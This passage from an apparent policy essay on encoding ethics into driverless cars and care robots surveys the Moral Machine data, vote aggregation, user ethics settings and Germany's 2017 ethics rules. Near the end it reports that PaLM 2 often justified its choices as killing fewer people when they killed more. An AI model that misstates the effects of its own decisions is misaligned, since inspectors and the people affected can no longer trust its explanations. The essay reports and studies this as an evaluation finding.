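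In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote count across the individual voter models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This tests the averaging but not the voter models, which are based on about 14 comparisons per person. In simulations with artificial voters, the method found the right winner 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92% with 100. Nobody knows how often the system chooses what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen.

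A smaller vote can produce better models. Some of the same researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted on who should receive it. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. Patients, relatives and nurses could vote in the same way on how often a care robot should ask again, and they would know what it is like to live with the result.

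Aggregating votes has advantages for lawmakers. Voters compare outcomes, so they don't have to agree on what "harm" means. A statute could require every maker to install the same published weights, and an inspector could check compliance in minutes. The vote also wouldn't override the law, because the system applies only to dilemmas that the car can't avoid and legal rules don't settle.

### What a poll can justify

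Someone has to choose which features of a dilemma to include before anyone votes. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether a car should take gender or profession into account when deciding who dies. Their features leave out the probability and severity of injuries, so voters could not choose a high risk of a broken leg over a small risk of death.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that facts about what people prefer, however many are collected, don't show what is right. If most people in a country care less about the lives of an ethnic minority, a car that follows their preferences will give those lives less weight. Kim and his co-authors point out that the designers of the Moral Machine, not the voters, made an ethical choice when they left race out of the scenarios.

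This is a good objection to anyone who says a poll reveals the moral truth. It is weaker against someone who wants a procedure for making law, since a vote in parliament doesn't prove that a tax is just either. But Waldron was defending legislatures, which debate before they vote. Visitors to a website compared pictures of crashes without hearing any arguments, and few could have expected their answers to be used to program a car. A poll might still give legislators useful evidence, but they would have to debate the weights and pass them into law before claiming the authority Waldron describes.

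### How much a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging gives a minority less than its share, even though everyone's weights affect the result. They study a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and count how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

Suppose 70% of voters care only about saving the young, and 30% care only about saving pedestrians. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 on a graph, with youth along the horizontal axis and pedestrians up the vertical one. The two arrows are at right angles. The average goes 0.7 along and 0.3 up, so its angle from the majority's arrow is

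> arctan(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 23°

The groups disagree about a dilemma when one option is better for the young and the other is better for pedestrians. If the differences between options are spread evenly over all directions, the minority's share of wins depends on how far the average has moved from the majority's direction toward the minority's. It has moved 23 of the 90 degrees between them, so 30% of the voters win about 26% of the disputes.

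The shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. If their arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average is only about 19 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins about one dispute in eight.

The majority can do even better by lying. It could pretend that it wants the car to hit pedestrians, when in fact it doesn't care about them. If it reports a weight of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for pedestrians, its answer on pedestrians cancels the minority's, because 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 is approximately zero. The average then matches the majority's true preferences, and the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a stable position, in which neither can gain by changing its answers. Visitors to a website had no reason to plan such lies, but campaign groups might if a law made every car follow the result.

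Members of real groups often disagree with each other, so the figure is unlikely to be exactly 26%. A 30% minority would do worse under a vote on each dilemma than under honest averaging, because the other 70% would outvote it every time. Calling honest averaging unfair assumes that a group is entitled to win in proportion to its numbers, which ordinary lawmaking doesn't offer.

One method does give proportional results. A computer could draw one voter at random for each dilemma and follow her preferences. The pedestrians' group would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. Economists have known about this method since the 1970s and generally find it unattractive, because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person drawn. A minister would probably also struggle to justify a death to the victim's family by explaining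 that the car had drawn a voter with unusual preferences.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Counting votes on each pair of options has a different problem, which the philosopher and mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose a panel with equal numbers of patients, nurses and relatives has to choose a care robot's response to a refused tablet:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
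|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Accept the refusal | Ask again | Tell the nurse |
| Nurses | Ask again | Tell the nurse | Accept the refusal |
| Relatives | Tell the nurse | Accept the refusal | Ask again |

The relatives most want the robot to tell the nurse, but if that isn't possible, they would rather it accepted the refusal than asked again. Two of the three groups therefore prefer accepting the refusal to asking again, two prefer asking again to telling the nurse, and two prefer telling the nurse to accepting the refusal. Whichever response the panel adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

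Whoever sets the voting order can therefore determine the result. If the panel first votes between accepting and asking again, accepting wins, then loses to telling the nurse. If it first votes between asking again and telling the nurse, asking again wins, then loses to accepting. A chairwoman who wants the robot to keep asking can get that result by starting with a vote between telling the nurse and accepting.

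The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is an example of a general difficulty. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. Suppose such a rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings and satisfy two conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

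Arrow showed that the only rules that qualify have a dictator, a single person whose preferences the group adopts whatever everyone else thinks.

The theorem doesn't rule out all democratic choice, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting works well, or to cases where people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. For example, if the relatives had preferred asking again to accepting, all three groups would have ranked the responses along a line from least to most intrusive, and asking again would have beaten both alternatives.

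A group can also give up Arrow's second condition. For example, it could award points for each place in a ranking and accept that adding an option nobody chooses may change the winner. The official who added up her moral theories' scores met a similar problem when she listed forcing the tablet into the patient's mouth as an option.

The system of Noothigattu and colleagues avoids cycles because it averages scores instead of rankings, which gives each option a single number, and numbers can always be put in order. But averaging scores requires comparing the strength of one person's preferences with another's, as in the case of Ruth and Omar. A legislature that uses this system has to defend that comparison.

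### Public input to AI companies

AI companies have tried milder versions of collective choice with language models. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model using the resulting principles. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their judgements with its written rules and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

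Neither exercise bound OpenAI, which chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. No law required it to ask anyone. A law requiring such consultations would still leave the outcome to the maker, as other process requirements do. To bind makers, the law would have to specify what happens when the public and the company disagree.

### The case for asking the user

Voting still produces one answer for everybody, but in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argues that some choices belong to the person in the car. He imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger.

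Millar thinks this question has no correct answer that an engineer could look up. For the passenger, it is a decision about the end of her life, and medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. Doctors explain the options, and she chooses whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated if her heart stops, even if they would have chosen differently. An engineer who fixes the car's response in advance takes a similar decision away from the passenger, which Millar calls "paternalism by design". As in medicine, he would have makers seek consent only for choices serious enough to need it.

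The comparison with medicine works only for part of the tunnel case. A patient who refuses chemotherapy mainly risks her own life, but a passenger who tells the car to stay on course risks the life of a child who hasn't agreed to it. Informed consent would support an old woman who tells her car to sacrifice her for a child, but it doesn't give any passenger the right to sacrifice the child instead.

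Millar's argument is much stronger for the care robot. The tablet goes into the woman's own body, and she could decide in advance, while calm, how often the robot may ask and whom it may tell. A law requiring makers to offer this choice would have to specify that the patient controls the setting, or the son who bought the robot might choose for her.

### A dial for selfishness

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how user choice could work in a car, using a knob with three basic settings. The altruistic setting favours people outside the car, the egoistic one favours passengers, and the impartial one gives every life the same importance.

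The proposal also includes a knob that turns smoothly, because real crashes involve probabilities. The knob's position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to another person's life. The car multiplies each person's weight by their risk of death and chooses the action with the lower result.

Suppose the passenger sets x, the weight on her own life, to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car chooses the lower score, so it swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian were 70%, staying on course would score only 0.28 and the car would not swerve. With equal weights, it would swerve in both cases.

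Extreme settings have alarming results. If x is 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to any risk of death above about 5%. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be and to hold the maker liable if its knob allows an illegal choice. Passengers who choose selfish settings might also pay more for insurance.

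So lawmakers would still have to decide how much more a passenger may value her own life than a stranger's. The knob also doesn't cover cases where the passenger is safe but the car has to hit one group of bystanders or another. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths in those cases.

Even "impartial" can mean different things. Suppose one pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if the car stays on course, and three passers-by each have a 60% chance if it swerves. A car that minimises expected deaths stays on course, because the expected toll is 0.9 deaths rather than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben, drawing on Rawls, would have the car protect whoever faces the worst prospect, so it would swerve to avoid imposing a 90% risk on anyone. Contissa and colleagues reject that result, arguing that a person who didn't know which of the four she would be would prefer the car to stay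 on course, because her chance of dying would be 22.5% instead of 45%. A maker selling a car with an "impartial" setting would have to choose between these meanings, and most buyers would never know that it had made a choice.

The main legal advantage of the knob is that it gives the choice to someone the law may excuse. The defence of necessity, which could excuse a woman for driving drunk to escape a violent partner, may also protect a driver who stays on course to save her own life, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer is in no danger, so he may not be able to use this defence. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may cover a passenger who chose her setting in advance, because the threat is to her own life.

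A court might disagree. The necessity defence normally requires a present danger, and a woman who turns the knob in her garage faces none. The defence also varies between countries. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat, although they believed they would otherwise starve. If the knob does relieve makers of liability, they can blame the customer, much as Bryson worried they would blame the machine.

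Many users will never change the ethical setting from the factory default. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* therefore argues for a hybrid approach in which the law requires particular default settings. This is sensible given how people behave, but it means that lawmakers have to choose values for everyone who keeps the default.

### Why everyone might want the same setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the law should impose one setting on all cars, and that this would be in people's own interests. If users choose for themselves, they will probably protect themselves, and everyone will be less safe.

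Suppose Anna and Ben drive on the same roads. Each can set the car to minimise total deaths or to protect its own passenger. Switching to self-protection lowers a driver's own risk by 1 death per million journeys but raises the other driver's risk by 2. If both start at 4 deaths per million, their risks are:

| | Ben minimises deaths | Ben protects himself |
|---|---|---|
| Anna minimises deaths | Anna 4, Ben 4 | Anna 6, Ben 3 |
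| Anna protects herself | Anna 3, Ben 6 | Anna 5, Ben 5 |

If Ben minimises deaths, Anna can cut her risk from 4 to 3 by protecting herself. If he protects himself, she can cut it from 6 to 5. So self-protection is better for her whatever he does, and the same goes for him. But if both choose it, each faces a risk of 5 instead of the 4 they would face if both minimised deaths. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anna and Ben would both benefit from a law that required them to minimise deaths.

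*Autonomous cars* (Pan 2022) summarises an example from Gogoll and Müller. Two people travel in one car and a third travels alone in another. Suppose the people in one of the cars must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose setting determines who dies. If both cars are set to minimise deaths, the lone traveller dies. If both are set to protect their own passengers, the lone traveller dies half the time and the pair die the other half, so the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to 1.5. A person who is equally likely to be any of the three therefore reduces her chance of dying from a half to a third by accepting a mandatory setting that minimises deaths.

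That last assumption is important because a widower who always drives alone would die in every such case under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if cars protected their own passengers. Parents who always travel with their children would be much safer. So Gogoll and Müller show that the mandatory setting would save lives overall, but not that everyone has a selfish reason to accept it. Lawmakers would have to ask the widower to accept more risk for other people's sake, as they do with many laws.

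The argument also applies only when one person's choice endangers others. If the woman with the tablet tells her robot to ask only once, her neighbour is no less safe, so there is no prisoner's dilemma and the argument doesn't affect Millar's case for letting her choose.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Survey respondents show the same temptation to protect themselves that Anna does. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in Science in 2016, reports six online studies of American residents. The studies had between 182 and 451 participants each, and 1,928 in total.

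In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second study, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

Participants were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. The third study asked 259 people to imagine riding with a member of their family. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among different programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars,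 but 33 for a car to buy themselves.

Participants did not want the law to solve the problem either. In the fifth study, with 376 people, support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was higher for cars than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last study, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying a car without such a regulation and 21 with it.

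Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 900 of every 1,000 road deaths if everyone used them, and a mandatory setting would prevent 5 more. The law would still increase deaths if it deterred more than about one driver in 180 from using them.

However, these answers are weak evidence about what buyers would do. The participants were online workers who earned 25 cents per survey and were not a representative sample of Americans. None of them was choosing a real car, and the questions asked them to picture their own deaths, which a car salesman would not do. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions on such a new issue may change. Companies such as Waymo now run driverless cars as taxis, and passengers may never ask about the setting.

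A later survey in Britain and Japan found a similar reluctance, though not always for selfish reasons. According to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, most Japanese respondents wanted cars to prioritize pedestrians, while British respondents were divided. Whatever the mandatory setting, fewer respondents in both countries were willing to buy a driverless car than when the question didn't specify a setting. The paper suggests that letting users choose might therefore put more driverless cars on the road and save more lives. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because mentioning any setting may remind people of crashes.

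The conflict between safety and self-interest may also be milder in ordinary driving, where cars deal with small risks and rarely with certain death. In a representative German survey, Krügel and co-authors showed people interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a driverless car should manoeuvre. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. A driver who would never buy a car that might sacrifice her for ten strangers may be happy with one that gives cyclists plenty of room.

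Everyday risks also make it hard to avoid choosing values. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. But Krügel and co-authors point out that a car distributes risk among road users even in normal traffic, and that a simple rule such as braking doesn't change this. A car that passes a cyclist at two metres instead of one may have to move closer to an oncoming lorry. Even if nobody calls it an ethics setting, the car's maker has to program some distance.

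## How far people disagree about what machines should do

Some people will object to any rule about how much room a driverless car must give cyclists. Lawmakers need to know how many object, and whether they reject the rule's aim or only the priority it gets. The sceptics assume that people disagree deeply about morality, while the Andersons expect people to agree more about how machines should behave than about how people should. Researchers have asked millions of people about driverless cars and a few thousand about care robots. Most respondents want broadly the same things but weigh them differently, and their answers can change with the wording of the question.

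### Forty million decisions about runaway cars

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, the website that supplied Noothigattu and colleagues with votes for their system. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site opened in 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. It showed players a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

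The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the victims: whether they were humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to save them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site mixed these factors at random so that the researchers could separate their effects. If the elderly pedestrians had always been jaywalking, the researchers could not have told whether players were penalising them for their age or for breaking the law.

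The researchers measured how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. When a car can save either a young group or an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they must have been about 0.745 and 0.255. Players therefore saved the young roughly three times out of four.

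Very different patterns of opinion can produce an average like this. The effect would be 0.49 if every player chose the young about three quarters of the time, depending on the other details of the scenario, or if about three quarters of players always chose the young and the rest always chose the old. In the first case everyone holds much the same view, with exceptions, while in the second about a quarter of the players hold a view that is incompatible with everyone else's.

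### Agreement in direction, disagreement in weight

Worldwide, players most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save people who were crossing legally, women, the fit and people of high status. They slightly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course rather than swerve.

Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. In these dilemmas, none of these characteristics reversed any preference, so conservatives and progressives leaned the same way on each one. Men and women both preferred to save women, for example, though the preference was 0.06 weaker among men. No characteristic changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1.

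Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also cared less than others about saving humans rather than pets.

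*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a paper on testing robots that run on language models, gives scores for four countries from the Moral Machine's website:

| Preference for saving | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of high status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

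These scores rank 117 countries from the weakest preference, at 0, to the strongest, at 1. Japan's zero therefore means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. Awad and colleagues plotted the underlying effects for 87 countries, including Japan. In all of them, the effects for saving more people and for saving the young were above 0.3, which means that players chose the larger group, or the younger one, at least about two-thirds of the time.

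People who share the same preferences but hold them with different strengths can still agree on a dilemma when every preference favours the same group. If a car must hit either one old man or three children, players in Tokyo and Mexico City will mostly give the same answer. But if it must hit either one child or three pensioners, the preference for saving the young conflicts with the preference for saving more people, and the answer depends on how strong each preference is. A law that required makers to protect human life, save as many people as possible and give special care to children would have broad support in all three clusters, but it wouldn't settle the second case because it doesn't rank the last two aims.

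Some of the differences follow features of the societies. Players from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger number of people, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The preference for saving people of high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality (a correlation of 0.41). A legislator might reasonably respect a country's view of jaywalking, which may reflect how its roads work, without wanting cars to favor people of high status.

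### Who the players were

The players were volunteers who had found a popular website, and nobody made sure that they represented their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive. But they argue that a representative survey of this size would have been nearly impossible, and that the answers fit other research on cultures. For instance, the more a country's culture resembled that of the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its players answered like Americans.

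This is good evidence that the answers aren't noise, but it doesn't show that the size of each preference is right. If most players in every country were keen followers of technology, the countries could still be ranked correctly even if every country's figures were wrong.

Smaller surveys with better samples help check the figures. Habla and colleagues put 12,815 decisions to a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes, according to the abstract reprinted by Healthcare Economist (2024). On average, respondents valued passengers and pedestrians equally when the two groups were alike and neither was to blame. They gave more weight to child pedestrians and less to pedestrians who had broken a social norm. In Sweden, at least, the preferences for children and rule-followers are not limited to people who happened to visit a website.

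### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine made players choose between two groups, so players who thought that cars should ignore gender could not say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this made players appear to favor inequality. They asked roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain, 2,352 in total, how makers should program cars. Half had to choose one of two groups, and the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

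When the only options were to save men or women, 87.7% chose to save women. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most popular answer on every other question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another study by the same researchers, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

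Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answer that the wording favoured equality. The first two options mentioned killing, for example killing children to save elderly people, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They point out that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

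The reply also describes unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After playing, users could set a slider for each factor, leaving it in the middle if they thought the factor shouldn't count. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. It was not the most common position for saving humans, saving more lives, saving the young or saving people who cross legally. The slider settings clearly contradicted players' choices in the dilemmas only on social status. Players had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when asked directly.

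The sliders are a fairer test than the dilemmas, but they aren't neutral either. Each one started near the position that the user's choices implied, so a user who had mostly saved children had to move the age slider to express a belief in equality.

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both find that most people want cars to save more people and, when asked directly, want them to ignore gender, fitness and status. The teams differ mainly over age. There is also some doubt about jaywalking, because 53.1% of those who saw Bigman and Gray's more neutral wording wanted cars to favour people who obey the law.

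### What "equally" tells a car to do

A car can't treat two people equally when it must hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose equality want impartiality, which means that the victims' personal characteristics must not influence the decision. This requirement leaves open how the car should decide. If a woman is standing in the car's path and it could swerve into a man, an impartial car could stay on course and kill the woman, choose at random, or alternate between men and women from one crash to the next.

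They tested these three rules on 102 participants, each of whom considered dilemmas about gender, social status and age. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Support for ignoring gender was 90% and for ignoring status 74%, but support for ignoring age was only 41%, with the other 59% preferring to save the young.

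Support for impartiality falls as the question says more about what the car will do, and it falls much further for age than for gender:

| Impartial option offered | Support for ignoring gender | Support for ignoring age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

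The last row comes from a small sample and a different questionnaire, so the wording may not explain all of the drop. Still, if a government banned cars from considering age, as a German ethics commission recommended in 2017, it could truthfully cite one of these surveys to show that most people agreed, and its opponents could cite another to show that most did not.

Even the preference for saving more people depends on which alternatives people are offered. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, report three experiments in which participants consistently supported a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. If the car had to kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, this rule would cause 5.5 deaths on average, compared with 1 if the car always saved the larger group. People who support equal chances and people who support saving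 the most lives can both say that they value every life equally. Like "harm", with its three readings, valuing lives equally is ambiguous, so the two sides can disagree without either being confused about what it wants.

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments with 523 participants, in which people preferred to leave decisions in driving dilemmas to human drivers rather than to the machine. This preference fits the Andersons' proposal to hand disputed decisions to a person, but it doesn't help when a car has no driver.

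### Opinion as a test of machines

Some computer scientists use the Moral Machine's results as a benchmark, which is a dataset with a way to score a program's performance on it. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this treats survey answers as a stand-in for moral facts, the same objection Kim, Donaldson and Hooker made to polls. He adds that philosophers did not design such dilemmas to have correct answers that a machine could be scored against.

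Players were slightly less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, so a benchmark built on their answers would reward a car for running over the criminal rather than the dog. LaCroix's objection doesn't apply to using the survey to find out how far people disagree, because that is a question about opinions. Awad and colleagues themselves say public preferences should not necessarily be the main guide to policy.

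Researchers have still usually compared language models with people by measuring how closely the models match the average human response. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) put up to 50,000 of the dilemmas to each of four models. Most of the models, like the players, preferred to save humans over pets and more people over fewer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences, though several of GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's. PaLM 2, a Google model, slightly favoured smaller groups, and often explained that its choice would kill fewer people when it would kill more. An inspector who followed Moor's advice and graded the justification without checking the facts would have passed PaLM 2 despite these errors.

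These models are now old, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement with human preferences improves steadily as models get bigger. But a model that matched the world average perfectly would still make choices that many of the people it serves disagree with, including players in the Eastern cluster who give less weight to youth.

A model's preferences can also change with a line of instructions. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a man, a very religious person or a progressive. The models' answers generally differed more between opposite personas than human players' answers differed between the corresponding groups, especially for political personas. GPT-4o normally favoured people of high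 status, as human players do, but it favoured people of low status when it played a progressive. Human progressives and conservatives had answered much alike, so the model exaggerated the difference between them.

The three models in this study were also old by 2026, and newer ones may behave more consistently. The result still suggests that if a maker or buyer can give a care robot a personality, inspectors should test more than its default behaviour, which may not show how it will treat the person it cares for.

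### Opinion about care robots

Many more people will live with machines that remind them to take medicine than will ever choose whom a runaway car should hit. The surveys of this everyday behavior are smaller than the Moral Machine but closer to the decisions most makers would face.

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) report four experiments in which 2,150 participants judged a nurse in a story. A doctor orders the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure that a patient takes medicine she has refused. The nurse either forces her or respects her refusal. Participants judged nurses who respected the refusal more favourably than nurses who obeyed the doctor, whether or not the patient later died and whether the doctor was a human or an AI. They judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did the same, but in the first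 experiment they rated robots and humans equally when the nurse respected the refusal.

The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted to the story with fear or aversion, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Several said that a human nurse could at least explain the order or ask the doctor what it meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication, and many insisted that the robot was not responsible, which is also Bryson's view.

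This is the clearest agreement in any of the surveys about care, but the story made it easier to reach because the nurse had reason to think the medicine wasn't absolutely necessary. People might be less tolerant of a refusal when the patient risks a stroke.

An earlier American survey, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, asked 223 people what a robot could acceptably do when a patient refused her medicine. It covered 12 possible responses and eight medical conditions of different severity. More than three quarters of the people agreed on about half of the combinations of response and condition. They widely accepted that the robot could ask again, and they rejected physical restraint for every condition. For the most severe conditions, they agreed that it could inform her doctor or someone she trusted, but for milder ones they were divided about telling anyone. So the surveys offer some support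 for a robot that tells the nurse about a missed heart tablet, but much less for one that reports a missed vitamin.

The same person can also hold conflicting views. In *Ethics 4.0*, a study of a similar refusal, participants found it more moral to respect the patient's wishes and saw the robot or human who did so as warmer. But they saw the robot or human who put her health first as more competent and more trustworthy. A maker might therefore build a different machine depending on whether it asked customers which robot was more ethical or which they would trust.

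People share a concern for privacy but don't always agree on how a robot should respect it. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that every group the researchers interviewed worried about privacy, and that people put it ahead of having a robot that knew them well. But one resident said that the robot shouldn't enter a resident's room without permission, while another wanted it to come in so that the resident could see who was there. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) rejected uniform designs. They thought that the right robot depended on the patient, the task and the setting, and that it should respect the patient's wishes.

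### Which clauses would be contested

Lawmakers could write a useful statute using only rules that these surveys show most people accept. It could require cars to put human lives before animals and to ignore gender, fitness and social status. It could forbid care robots to restrain patients who refuse treatment, but allow the robots to ask again. Opponents could object that the statute was unnecessary, or that a survey gives lawmakers no authority, but they would find it hard to argue that it imposed one group's morality on everyone else.

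Clauses on age or jaywalkers would be much more contested, as would a clause saying what an impartial car must do once it has ignored everything personal about the victims. A car would need these clauses when harm is unavoidable, although real driving mostly involves small risks rather than certain deaths. For care robots, the contested clauses concern when to tell other people about a refusal and how far to put a patient's health before her wishes.

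The surveys therefore count against the strongest form of the sceptics' argument, because moral disagreement affects some parts of the duty more than others. They support the sceptics more on the details, as the answers about equal treatment show.

Letting each user choose, as Millar suggested, would settle some of these disputes, such as whether a robot may enter a resident's room uninvited, but not whether a car should spare a child or a pensioner when it can't avoid both.

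## Germany's rules for driverless cars as a test of whether the duty can be written

German law bars carmakers from programming a driverless car to spare a child over a pensioner because the child is younger. Parliament added that ban to the Road Traffic Act in 2021, along with two other ethical requirements, and the authorities may not approve a driverless car that fails any of the three. The sceptics argue that any such law must either leave the choice of values open or impose some people's morality on the rest, and the German rules do some of each in different clauses.

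### What the Ethics Commission recommended

The rules began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed in 2016. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of Germany's largest motoring club. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, and four of them matter most for crashes.

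Rule 2 puts the protection of people ahead of every other benefit, such as shorter journeys. The state may license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers do.

Under Rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The members knew that following the rule could still lead to people being hurt. For example, a car that hits a road tanker to avoid a cyclist damages only property at first, but the oil spill may hurt many people. They adopted the rule anyway because it gives the right result in most cases and engineers can build it into a car, while no car can yet predict such remote consequences.

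According to Rule 8, real dilemmas, in which the car must choose between one human life and another, depend so much on the situation that nobody can standardise them or program a response that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that he was not to blame. The judge decides this afterwards, knowing what the driver faced, whereas a programmer must choose the car's response years earlier, without knowing the situation.

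Rule 9 has four parts. Programmers must not distinguish between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, because a car that reduces injuries by hitting one person instead of five seems to offset the one against the five.

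The Ethics Commission also considered cases like the heart tablet. In a passage about cars that refuse to start for a tired driver, it discussed care robots that force patients to take their medicine "supposedly for their own good". It thought patients must keep the right to decide, and that machines which issue binding commands are incompatible with human autonomy. The law that followed covers only vehicles, so it does not bind makers of care robots.

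### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

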